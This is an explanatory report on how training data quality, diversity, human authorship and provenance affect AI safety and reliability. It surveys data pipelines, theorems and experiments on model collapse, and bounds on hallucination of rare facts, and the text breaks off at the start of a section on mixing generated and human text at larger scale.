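# How training data quality and provenance affect the safety and reliability of AI systems

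## What training data is and how it could affect safety

Training data is the text, images, code or other material from which an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns. People made most of it, but a growing share comes from AI models. Researchers study how the make-up of this data affects a model's behaviour, for example whether it states falsehoods, repeats abuse or helps with a crime. In debates over copyright, some rightsholders and legislators also argue that protecting human creators makes AI safer, which others dispute.

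### From raw data to a finished model

Most current models are neural networks, programs built from layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, or weight. During training, a computer feeds the network an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For a language model, the basic exercise is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an existing passage. Image models learn from a different exercise. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba trained its image generator, Qwen-Image. The training process blends a compressed form of each picture with random noise, and the network learns to predict the difference between the picture and the noise, using the picture's caption as a guide. Once the network can do this at every level of noise, it can gradually turn pure noise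 into a new picture.

Neither exercise includes a separate signal for whether a passage is true or a picture is decent. At this stage, what the network learns about either depends on which examples are in its training data and how often they appear.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes AI development as a series of stages that often overlap. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pretraining, the largest stage, a neural network learns from billions or trillions of examples and becomes a base model. Post-training then shapes how the base model behaves. Next, developers combine the model with other software, such as a chat window or a filter that blocks harmful requests, release the resulting system, and keep monitoring and updating it. People choose data at each of the first three stages.

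Few developers publish those choices in full. The Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 language models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the work step by step. The developers began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used a blocklist to remove spam and adult sites, and simple rules to remove pages that were too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols. They also removed anything not in English. After these steps, 38.8 billion documents remained. Removing exact and near copies left 9.7 billion.

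A classifier, a small program that sorts text, then scored every document for quality. The team had trained it to tell chosen sample texts from ordinary web pages, so "quality" meant resemblance to the samples. Because some of the samples were conversations with chatbots, a page written by a person could score well for resembling machine-written text. The score influenced how often a page appeared in the training data. In one example of the method, the top 5% of documents appear seven times and the bottom 40% never appear.

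Ettinger and colleagues also had to decide how much text to include on each topic. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures of topics, tested them, and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on average. That mixture had a far larger share of science and software text than the web does. When the team changed the tests to favour mathematics or coding, the procedure produced a mixture suited to those skills instead. The final pretraining mix contained about 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 0.04% came from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks.

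Developers of image generators also make judgements of taste. *Lens* (2026), a paper on another image generator, lists nine cleaning steps that left about 800 million pictures. One step discards pictures that a program predicts people will find unattractive. Another removes pictures with watermarks, treating the marks as flaws even though they often identify a photograph's owner.

Post-training uses much less data than pretraining, and people choose it more carefully. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a small dataset, often example questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for the better ones. Human raters may judge the answers, or a program may check them, as with sums or code. The people who write the examples, rate the answers and set the tests all shape the result. Post-training can correct what a model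 learned earlier or merely hide it, so studying only the base model cannot establish how the finished product will behave.

The largest commercial models draw on more kinds of sources. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public datasets, licensed works, private collections from third parties, pages from the company's own web crawler, user data, output from other AI models and text from physical documents the company acquired. Anthropic puts the total at more than 10 trillion tokens and more than a billion images but does not give each source's share.

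### Reliability and safety

A reliable model gives correct answers consistently. Engineers' definitions also include the conditions of use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, uses the definition in an international standard, under which a reliable item performs as required, without failure, for a given time and in given conditions.

Both halves of the definition, correctness and consistency, matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by running each task several times and computing (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that succeeds half the time scores 0, while a model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Consistency is worth little without correctness, and the paper measures accuracy separately. Across 15 models and two sets of tests, it found that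 recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Data that raises a model's average score may therefore improve its reliability less than one would expect from the score.

Safety means that a model does not cause harm or help others cause it, and that it behaves as its developers intended. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for how often an AI agent (a system that takes actions for its user) breaks its constraints and how bad the consequences are. They leave this measure out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide the risk from an agent that acts safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise describes most agent failures as harmless and a few as disastrous.

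A model can be reliable without being safe. For example, a chemistry assistant that gives anyone who asks the same correct recipe for a nerve agent every time is reliable but dangerous. Accurate chemistry texts in its training data would have helped to make it both. Evidence that some kind of data improves a model's answers therefore does not establish whether that data improves safety.

### Four properties that come apart

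Arguments about training data often run together its quality, its diversity, its human authorship and its provenance.

Data quality means how accurate, clean and fit for its purpose the data is, so it can be judged only against a stated purpose and measure. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared an unfiltered pool of web text with several filtered datasets. The unfiltered pool produced the lowest prediction error when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. With a smaller model or less training, filtered text did better. The "low-quality" pages therefore contained something useful that a model with enough capacity could learn. However, the best result came from a model with a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. Prediction error also doesn't measure harm, because a model may lower its error by getting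 better at predicting abuse.

Diversity is how much of the relevant range of people, languages, subjects and styles a collection of data covers, so nobody can judge it from a single document. The *Data Quality Management Guidebook* from Japan's AI Safety Institute gives the exclusion of minority dialects as an example of a diversity failure. The guidebook treats representativeness as a separate characteristic, meaning that the data matches the population or conditions the system will encounter. A dataset with a little text in every dialect would be diverse but still misrepresent how most people speak.

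Human authorship concerns whether a person or a model made the material. This distinction can be hard to apply because a single training example may combine a photograph taken by a person with a caption written by a model. The Qwen-Image developers excluded pictures generated by other AI models, on the grounds that such pictures contain visual faults, garbled text and biases. Yet they had an AI model write many of the captions because its descriptions were fuller than those on the original websites. They kept some of the original captions because people had supplied facts, such as the names of plants, that machine captions often lacked.

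Provenance is where data came from, who made it, how it was collected and under what permission. *Data Provenance*, from the US research organisation RAND, uses a narrower definition from IBM that covers only the record of the data's origins and what has happened to it since. Permission is separate from that record, since a developer could keep perfect records of pirated books, or pay for a licensed archive whose owner doesn't know who wrote half of it. NIST also separates the two, linking provenance records to transparency and accountability, and treating copyright as a matter of legal compliance. Records may improve safety by helping a developer find tampered files or trace a fault to its source, but it is less clear how a licence would help.

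Data can have one of these properties without the others. A publisher can license a diet book whose advice is wrong, and a pirated chemistry textbook is as accurate as a paid-for copy. Some web forums are full of abuse written by people, while a model can generate a proof that passes a line-by-line check by computer. A million accurate, licensed, human-written articles from one country's newspapers would still leave out most of the world.

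A licence could still be a fair sign of accuracy in practice, because material that publishers license has often been edited. But the accuracy would then come from the editing, so a developer could look for edited text directly, whatever its legal status.

### The argument in steps

The case for protecting creators as a safety measure has three steps, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Protecting creators keeps human work coming.** Copyright, payment for licences and opt-outs (signals that a work may not be used for AI training) give people a reason to go on writing, drawing and reporting. To support this, someone has to show that people produce more new work, or better work, with the protection than they would without it. That is a question about livelihoods and motives, and experiments on models cannot answer it.

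2. **That work is better training data.** The comparison has to be with what developers would otherwise use, which might be generated data, older human work or human work taken without permission. The evidence needed is a set of models alike in everything except the origin of their data. Research on model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models, bears on this step.

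3. **Better data makes models safer.** Here the tests have to measure harmful or unintended behaviour as well as accuracy, preferably after post-training. AISI Japan places data quality at the foundation of both reliability and safety, but as a principle for managers to adopt. The guidebook supports it with examples of what can go wrong, and examples do not measure the size of an effect.

"Better" has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. If human work is better in the sense that it teaches a model more facts, but safer models come from data without dangerous facts, the second and third steps could both be true and the conclusion would still not follow.

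The argument also depends on new work reaching the training corpus. Protection can help pay for new work, but it can also keep that work out. If an author opts out and keeps writing, the model learns nothing from the new books. The argument therefore supports arrangements in which creators are paid and developers get the work much more strongly than it supports a simple right to refuse.

### What each kind of evidence can show

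A theorem establishes what must happen if certain assumptions hold. For instance, mathematicians can prove that a particular way of training on generated data destroys variety. Once they have proved it, the remaining disagreement is about whether real developers train that way.

In a controlled training run, researchers train two or more models that differ only in their data, then compare them. A difference larger than the normal variation between runs must come from the data, so this is the most direct evidence for the second and third steps. Training a large model many times is too expensive, so researchers usually work with small ones. The models that Ettinger and colleagues used to choose their mixture of topics had about a thousandth as many parameters as the largest Olmo 3 model. Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. In the filtering experiments, the ranking of the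 datasets changed with model size and length of training.

Auditors examine the dataset itself, for example by counting languages, searching for illegal images or tracing licences. They can establish that something is present and roughly how much of it there is, but they cannot tell from the dataset alone whether a model learned from it or whether post-training later suppressed what the model learned. They also need access to the data. Anyone can inspect the Olmo 3 corpus, but readers of Anthropic's summary cannot tell even roughly what share of the Claude Opus 5 corpus was licensed text.

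A natural experiment uses a change that researchers did not arrange. For example, when a country rewrites its copyright law or a group of websites blocks AI crawlers, researchers can compare what happens there with what happens elsewhere. Comparing a model whose developers avoided copyrighted works with an ordinary model is a looser version of this method, because the two will usually also differ in size, budget and post-training. There is little alternative to natural experiments for the first step of the argument, because nobody can give copyright to only a random half of the world's novelists. However, other things change at the same time. If fewer books appear in the years after a new law, the cause may be the law or a recession.

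## Mathematical results on generated data and rare facts

Nobody can calculate exactly what repeated training will do to a neural network with billions of weights, so mathematicians study much simpler models, for which they can prove what happens when one model learns from another's output. Their results help assess the claim that human work is better training data than the alternatives, because they show what is lost from the original data and under what conditions.

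### A bell curve that learns from itself

The simplest case uses a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve that roughly describes the heights of adult men. The curve is defined by two numbers, its mean (the centre) and its variance (a measure of spread). Training this model means estimating both numbers from a sample, and generating data means drawing new random values from the estimated curve.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which brought model collapse to wide attention, uses this example. The paper divides collapse into two stages. Early on, the models lose information about the tails, the rare values far from the centre. Later they settle on a distribution that looks little like the original data, often with much less variety.

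The procedure starts with M values drawn from the original data. Each round calculates the mean and variance of the current values, then replaces those values with M new ones drawn from a Gaussian with that mean and variance.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, write out what happens to the variance. If s² is the variance in one generation, the variance in the next is

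s² × Q / (M − 1)

where Q is a random number that follows a chi-squared distribution and averages M − 1. The multiplier Q / (M − 1) therefore averages exactly 1, so the expected variance stays the same from one generation to the next. In any single round a fall is slightly more likely than a rise, but the rises are larger on average.

The typical variance still shrinks, because the random errors multiply. A loss of 10% followed by a gain of 10% gives 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, a net loss of 1%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it easier to total the losses over many generations. The logarithm of the multiplier averages about −1 / (M − 1). With M = 100, that is −0.0101 per generation, or −1.01 after 100 generations, and e^(−1.01) is 0.36. Half of all runs therefore end with less than about 36% of the original variance. (The rule of thumb e^(−k/M), for k generations,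 gives 37%.) If the modeller estimates the variance by dividing by M instead of M − 1, as in standard maximum likelihood, the median drops to about 13%.

In the middle half of runs, the final variance is between about 0.14 and 0.95 of the original, and in roughly a quarter of runs it is higher than at the start. Those runs keep the average across all runs equal to the original variance, even though most runs lose variety. A run has no tendency to return to the original variance, because each new model is trained only on the latest sample. Once the variance is close to zero, the samples are nearly identical, which leaves the next model almost no variation to learn from. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance converges to zero with probability 1.

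The tails shrink first because their probability falls much faster than the variance. In the original curve, about one value in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the mean (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). Once the variance has fallen to 36% of its original value, with the mean unchanged, fewer than one value in a million lies beyond that same distance. Meanwhile, the share of values within one original standard deviation of the mean rises from 68% to about 90%, so a test made up mostly of ordinary cases could miss the loss of rare ones.

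Words show the same effect more directly. Suppose the "model" is just a table of how often each word occurs, and it generates a new corpus by drawing words at those frequencies. A word that occurred once in a long corpus has about a 37% chance of not being drawn at all. If it isn't drawn, its frequency becomes zero and no later generation can bring it back. Suresh and colleagues derived a formula for the chance that a word survives, which gives these values:

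| Times the word occurs in the original corpus | Chance of survival after 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

Suresh and colleagues consider their results fairly reassuring because frequent words take a long time to disappear and the Gaussian collapses more slowly with larger samples. With a million values per generation instead of 100, the typical variance would fall by only about 0.01% over 100 generations. Larger samples help less with rare words, because a larger corpus usually adds new words that occur only once.

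All the losses described so far come from chance in sampling. Shumailov and colleagues also identify errors that arise when a model is too simple to represent the data or its training procedure is imperfect. Either kind of error can speed up or slow down the collapse.

Their proofs also depend on the strong assumption that each model trains only on the output of the model just before it. (*Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed misprinted symbols in the article's original statement of this assumption.) This would describe a developer who deletes the entire old corpus before each training run, which few developers have a reason to do.

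### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what changes if developers keep the old data and add the generated data to it. They used linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, such as a house's price from its floor area and age. The true weights are fixed but unknown. Each of the T training examples has d inputs and an answer that includes random noise with variance σ².

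The first model estimates the weights from real examples. It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model trains on those. The researchers measure each model's error against the true weights. For the first model, the error is

σ²d / (T − d − 1)

so it rises with the noise and the number of inputs and falls with the number of examples.

If each generation's output replaces the previous training data, every model reproduces its predecessor's errors and adds its own. These new errors are independent and equal in size, so the total after n generations is n times the first model's error. An earlier paper proved this, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues used the result for comparison.

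If the data accumulates, the new mistakes carry less weight each time. At generation n, the corpus consists of n equal blocks. The best fit to the older n − 1 blocks is simply the previous model, and the newest block also follows the previous model, apart from its fresh noise. That noise affects only one block in n, so it shifts the estimate by 1/n of the usual amount. Because the error is squared, the contribution is 1/n². The total after n generations is the first model's error multiplied by

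1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered an intermediate case, in which the developer discards the old data but makes each generated dataset larger than the last, matching the size the corpus would have reached if the old data had been kept. The error then grows roughly as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which rises slowly but has no upper limit. The table shows the error in all these cases as a multiple of the first model's error.

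| Generation | Data replaced, same size | Data replaced, growing size | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

The middle column shows that something besides size protects the accumulated corpus. At generation 100 both corpora are the same size, but the accumulated one still includes the real examples and all the earlier, less distorted copies. Purely generated data can also remain stable if it grows fast enough. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) shows that the accumulated error stays finite if the dataset grows somewhat faster than in proportion to the generation number. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, strengthened the results for regression and Gaussians so that they apply to almost every run, not just to averages.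 Ott found that collapse occurs unless the data grows fast enough or the developer keeps the earlier data.

In the accumulation theorem, nobody adds new human data after the first round. By generation 100, real examples make up 1% of the corpus, and the error is still below its upper bound. But the generated data never improves the model, and the best model in the series is the first, which was trained only on real data. The theorem also assumes that the developer trains on the entire corpus each time, so training takes more computation with every generation. It further assumes that the first batch of real data was a representative sample of what the model must predict. If the world changes, keeping old data won't help the model learn about the change.

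In the experiments that accompanied the proof, small language models followed the same pattern, with error rising under replacement but not under accumulation.

### When the generated data has a fixed error

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this conclusion. It proves that even a small, constant share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. The abstract gives 1% as an example.

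They too used linear regression, but with a different kind of generated data. The real examples follow one set of weights and the generated examples follow another. The average squared gap between the two sets of answers is c², which serves as a measure of how bad the generated data is. If p is the share of generated examples and n is the total number of examples, the error for a large corpus is approximately

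σ²d/n + p²c²

The left-hand term comes from noise and shrinks as the corpus grows. The right-hand term doesn't contain n, so it does not change. A model that cannot distinguish the two kinds of example learns a blend of the two rules, and more data only makes its estimate of that blend more precise.

Suppose d = 100, σ² = 1, c² = 1 and p = 1%. With a million examples, each term is 0.0001, so the total error is 0.0002. With 100 million examples, the noise term falls to 0.000001, but the total is still about 0.0001. The hundredfold increase in data halves the error, whereas with clean data it would cut the error to a hundredth of its original value. If 10% of the corpus were generated, the error floor would be 0.01, a hundred times higher.

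"Collapse" is a strong word for the 1% case, since the model in the example is still very accurate but has stopped improving. That would be a serious problem for a developer who spends heavily on larger corpora in the hope of steady gains, but it is different from a model degenerating into nonsense.

The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the errors in generated data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume that a model errs only because it was trained on a limited, noisy sample. A larger sample produces a better model, which generates better data, so the errors shrink as the corpus grows. Dohmatob and colleagues hold c² fixed while the corpus grows without limit, as if the generated examples all came from a source with a permanent bias. They also ask whether the error falls to zero as more data arrives, whereas the accumulation theorem shows only that it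 stays below a fixed ceiling.

Real generated text probably contains both kinds of error. A better model makes fewer random mistakes, but text written by a chatbot in 2023 stays on the web with its errors even as later models improve. Developers also often set chatbots to favour likely words, which skews their output in a way that more training data wouldn't correct. The fixed-error theorem is a fair reason for caution about collecting such text indiscriminately, but how much it matters in practice depends on c², which can't be derived from a theorem.

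Giving generated examples less weight doesn't remove the error floor in this model unless the weight falls to nearly zero. Dohmatob and colleagues found one procedure that restores the benefit of scale. In each round, the developer trains on a mixture with a fixed share of real data, uses the resulting model to generate better data, and mixes that with real data again. The error settles at 1/(1 − p²) times that of an all-real corpus of the same size, where p is the generated share. If half the corpus is generated, that factor is 1.33. In their simulations, however, this procedure did worse than training on the real half alone, and it requires the developer to know which data is real.

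They also found that the effect of model size varies. When the generated data differs markedly from the real data, larger models generally degrade more because they have the capacity to fit its errors. The theory predicts that this trend can reverse once models exceed a certain size relative to the dataset.

### Disagreement over what counts as collapse

The dispute over model collapse is partly about what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. In some, collapse means that average error on real data rises, whether a little, catastrophically or without limit. In others, it means that the distribution of the model's output changes, for instance by losing variety, losing rare cases or including things that never occurred in the original data. Another definition covers the result in *Strong Model Collapse*,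 where extra data stops bringing the expected improvement.

Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define model collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment with an image model whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

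Shumailov and colleagues proved that when a Gaussian is repeatedly refit to its own samples, its variance falls to zero and its expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean wanders, not because variety is lost. Each refit moves the mean by a small random amount, and after k generations its average squared displacement is k/M times the original variance, where M is the number of samples per generation. Yet Suresh and colleagues proved that in almost every individual run the mean eventually settles, since the steps shrink along with the variance. The average displacement keeps growing because of a few runs in which the variance happens to become very large.

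Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most alarming predictions rely on unrealistic conditions, above all the deletion of old data. Two of the four also worked on the accumulation paper, so their survey is not neutral. They still treat the loss of rare cases as a real threat that deserves more attention. Confusion over terms has continued since their paper. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that researchers still have no general definition.

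### Checking generated data before using it

In the results so far, models trained on an earlier model's output without filtering. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect of checking the generated data and discarding part of it before training. In the task it considers, a model answers questions drawn from the real distribution, and each question has two possible answers.

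Let p now be the share of generated answers that are wrong. The checker keeps a share φ of the right answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. After checking, right answers outnumber wrong ones if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which is the same as saying that p is below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Below this point, a model trained on unlimited checked data reaches 100% accuracy. Above it, most of the answers that pass the check are wrong, so the model learns the opposite of the truth and its accuracy is zero.

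The checker doesn't need to be very good. Suppose 60% of the generated answers are wrong, and the checker keeps 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it keeps 36 right and 18 wrong. The breakdown point is then 75% wrong answers, above the 60% in this data, so the theorem predicts perfect accuracy. Without a checker, the breakdown point is 50%, and training on the same data would ruin the model.

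The jump between perfect success and total failure depends on the idealised setting, which has infinite data, only two possible answers, and a checker that judges each example independently. Errors that the generator and checker share would be more troublesome than the independent mistakes in this model, because a checker that has learned the same myth as the generator will approve it every time.

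The result explains why generated data works well where answers are easy to check. A computer can run a program or verify a proof much more easily than it can write one. Feng and colleagues trained a small network to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. Its first answer was accurate to within 1% on 20% of problems. When they generated 50 candidate answers for each problem, at least one met that standard on 60% of problems. But the candidate that the network ranked highest was accurate no more often than its first answer had been, so finding the good answers took information from outside the network.

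A checker can throw out a wrong answer, but it cannot restore a topic that the generator no longer mentions, and this limit matters for rare facts. In the word example, checking would not bring back a word once its frequency had fallen to zero. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the questions still come from the real distribution.

### How much outside data is enough

If new data from outside keeps arriving, it can replace what the loop loses. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, set out to calculate the ratio of human to generated data that would guarantee stability. In their model, each round adds both kinds of data to a growing corpus in a fixed ratio, which they write as μ. The model has a list of possible outputs, each with a probability. The human data pulls those probabilities back towards their original values, while imperfect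 training and the "temperature" setting push them away. (Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest outputs when it generates text.)

The rarest output largely determines how much human data the guarantee requires. One condition is that μ times the probability of the rarest output must exceed the largest training error. If that error is 0.0001, μ must be more than 0.1 when the rarest output has a probability of one in a thousand, and more than 100 when the probability is one in a million. The second case requires at least 100 human examples for every generated one.

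The full theorem is stricter. Marchi and colleagues argue that earlier work set the requirement too low because it used ordinary geometric distance, which makes very different distributions look close when there are many possible outputs. With a more suitable measure, the ratio of human to generated examples needed for their guarantee rises steeply with the number of outputs. For 1,000 equally likely outputs at the standard temperature of 1, their formula gives more than two million human examples for each generated one.

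No developer could meet that two-million-to-one requirement, but the theorem gives only a sufficient condition for stability, and a much lower ratio may also be enough. At a temperature of 1 and with no training error, the equation that Marchi and colleagues start from leads back to the human distribution for any ratio above zero. The theory so far gives developers little guidance on the right mix. The dependence on rare outputs is more informative, because it agrees with the Gaussian and word-count results that rare outputs are most at risk.

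In practice, models also learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means that the second trains on the first's output. The paper defines collapse as a model having much larger error than it would after training on the same amount of natural data. Whether a model collapses depends on the pattern of arrows. A model that learns only from itself collapses. A model that learns from both a reliable source and a collapsing model can also collapse, because the collapsing model's growing errors keep reaching it.

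In this framework, a source is stable if it doesn't change from round to round. Natural data is stable, and so is a model that has stopped training. Models trained on a frozen model's output will inherit its errors, but those errors don't grow. This fits the common practice of training a small model on the output of a larger, finished one.

### Facts that appear only once

Generated data is one reason a model may lose rare facts, but other work shows that a model will make mistakes about them even if its entire corpus is human-written and true. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied "arbitrary" facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts the way they can work out the sum of two numbers. To "hallucinate" is to state a falsehood as fluently as a truth.

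Their theorem applies to calibrated base models. A language model is calibrated if, roughly speaking, its probabilities match the frequencies in the text it imitates. If a group of statements that the model considers equally probable makes up 5% of its output, that group should also make up about 5% of real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of the next token.

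For a calibrated base model, the error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The exact bound subtracts small corrections, including one for sampling error and one for miscalibration.

Suppose a corpus contains a billion true statements of people's birthdays, of which 800 million concern people whose birthdays appear many times and 200 million concern people whose birthdays appear once. Under a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate, the share of statements about people who appear once, here 20%, is roughly the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will concern someone who isn't in the corpus. The intuition is that if one statement in five was the only one about its subject, the source is still producing new people at about that rate.

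A calibrated model must therefore make about 20% of its birthday statements about people whose birthdays are not in its training data. If it stated only birthdays from the training data, those would make up 100% of its birthday statements instead of the 80% that calibration requires. For the remaining people, every date is about equally plausible, so a guess is right about once in 365 attempts. Multiplying 20% by 364/365 gives an error rate of 19.9%.

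The bound uses the number of birthdays that appear once in the training data to estimate how many are missing from it. The model may still have memorised the once-seen birthdays perfectly. The estimate assumes that the statements are independent. If a developer copied every document in the corpus, no birthday would appear only once, but the copies would give the model no new facts.

Every statement in the example was true, so cleaning the data would have changed nothing. The errors come from what the corpus leaves out, and only data containing the missing facts would reduce them. Collecting more data helps if it covers more of the people the model will have to discuss, but helps less if each new batch adds more obscure people who are mentioned only once. By contrast, Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times or follow from a rule, such as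 arithmetic. If a model gets those wrong, the cause must be something else, such as errors in the data or a network that is too small.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". A model that always gave that reply would never state a falsehood, so errors are avoidable in a finished product. Base models rarely abstain because they imitate human writing, and people seldom write down that they don't know something, such as a stranger's birthday.

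Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but the model then no longer imitates its corpus and so loses calibration in the theorem's sense. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that common tests discourage abstaining. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", a guess can only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the test and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points. A model that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points and does better to abstain. Abstaining makes a model more reliable by reducing false statements, but the model still needs more data to learn the missing birthday or a way to look it up.

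The bound also identifies one source of the errors that matter in the collapse theorems. If the model in the example generated new birthday statements and nobody checked them, about one in five would be false. In the next model's training corpus, a false birthday that appears once would look the same as a true one.

### What the theorems say about human authorship

None of these theorems contains a variable for who wrote the data. Marchi and colleagues define "human data" in a footnote as data from any fixed external distribution. Dohmatob and colleagues count data as synthetic whenever its distribution differs from the one they test the model on. By that definition, articles by British journalists would be synthetic data for a model meant to predict how Australians write. Machine output that matched the target distribution perfectly would be real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues began their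 language experiments with a "real" dataset of children's stories that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written.

In these results, a model is protected by a connection to something outside the loop. That can be an archive from before the loop began, a stream of new observations, a checker with independent information, or a model that has stopped changing. People provide much of this. A reporter who attends a council meeting records facts that no model could derive from older text, and the once-seen-facts bound implies that a model without those facts must guess or abstain. But new facts can also come from instruments such as weather stations. Human writing doesn't always contain them, since a person who rewrites an encyclopaedia entry may add none. The theorems are therefore a reason to prefer first-hand reporting and research to human writing in general as sources of rare facts.

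The accumulation result also weakens the argument that preventing model collapse requires a continuing supply of new human work. In the mathematical model behind that result, error stays bounded without new human data if developers keep their existing archives. New human work is still necessary where the world changes or the archive has gaps.

The theorems measure prediction error, variety and false statements. They don't account for permission, payment or safety, so a model that could no longer reproduce a rare recipe for a poison would count as having deteriorated, just like one that could no longer describe a rare disease.

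## Experiments that train models on generated data

The theorems concern bell curves, word counts and linear regression. To test whether neural networks behave the same way, researchers train a model, have it generate a corpus, train the next model on that corpus and repeat.

### Small models retrained on their own output

In the best-known of these experiments, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model, on wikitext2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the released model in every generation because training from scratch each time would have taken too many resources. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the fine-tuned model continue each block for another 64. These continuations, which together were as long as the original dataset, became the next generation's training data. The paper shows sample output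 up to generation 9, counting the model fine-tuned on real articles as generation 0.

The team measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average prediction error per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 on the Wikipedia text before fine-tuning on the real articles and 34 afterward.

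When the researchers kept no original data, performance fell "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The article's wording is ambiguous, but if it means a rise above the baseline of 34, the later models scored between 54 and 62, still much better than 115. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation, performance degraded only slightly. They also trained that version for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data.

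The decline is easier to see in the samples. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the generation 0 model continued with more architecture, generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Because the output was repetitive, the researchers tried penalising repeated phrases, but perplexity then doubled.

Generating the text with beam search probably sped up the decline. Beam search looks for a highly likely continuation instead of drawing one at random, so common phrases were over-represented from the first round. However, the prompts always came from real articles, which kept some human text in the process.

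### When the data accumulates

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained their language models from scratch on 470 million tokens of children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new set of stories of the same size. One series of models trained only on the newest set, while the other trained on all the sets so far, including the original. The table shows their reported errors converted to perplexity. These values can't be compared with those for Wikipedia because the stories are much easier to predict.

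| Model and temperature | First model | Fourth, data accumulated | Fourth, data replaced | Tenth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 1.0 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 337 | about 19,000 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, 1.0 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 9.3 | not reported |

At the lower temperature, which favours likely words, replacing the data left the model hardly able to predict the original stories by the tenth round. When the data accumulated instead, the temperature made almost no difference.

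Perplexity even fell slightly when the data accumulated, but the larger dataset also meant more training steps, so the drop does not show that the models learned anything new from the generated stories. Size alone did not keep perplexity from rising, however. When the researchers replaced the old stories with a generated set as large as the accumulated one, the small GPT-2 model's perplexity still rose to 8.8 by the fourth round.

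The same team found a less reassuring result with images of faces. When each generation's images replaced the previous ones, the model ended up producing essentially one face. When the images accumulated, error still rose, though far more slowly, and the generated faces mostly lost details such as glasses. The model could still reproduce glasses in a photograph it was shown, even though it had stopped generating them unprompted.

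Many later experiments have used equally small models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* mainly used OPT-125m and the smallest GPT-2, with 0.8 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix was about seven million times larger than that dataset.

### Mixing generated and human text at larger scale

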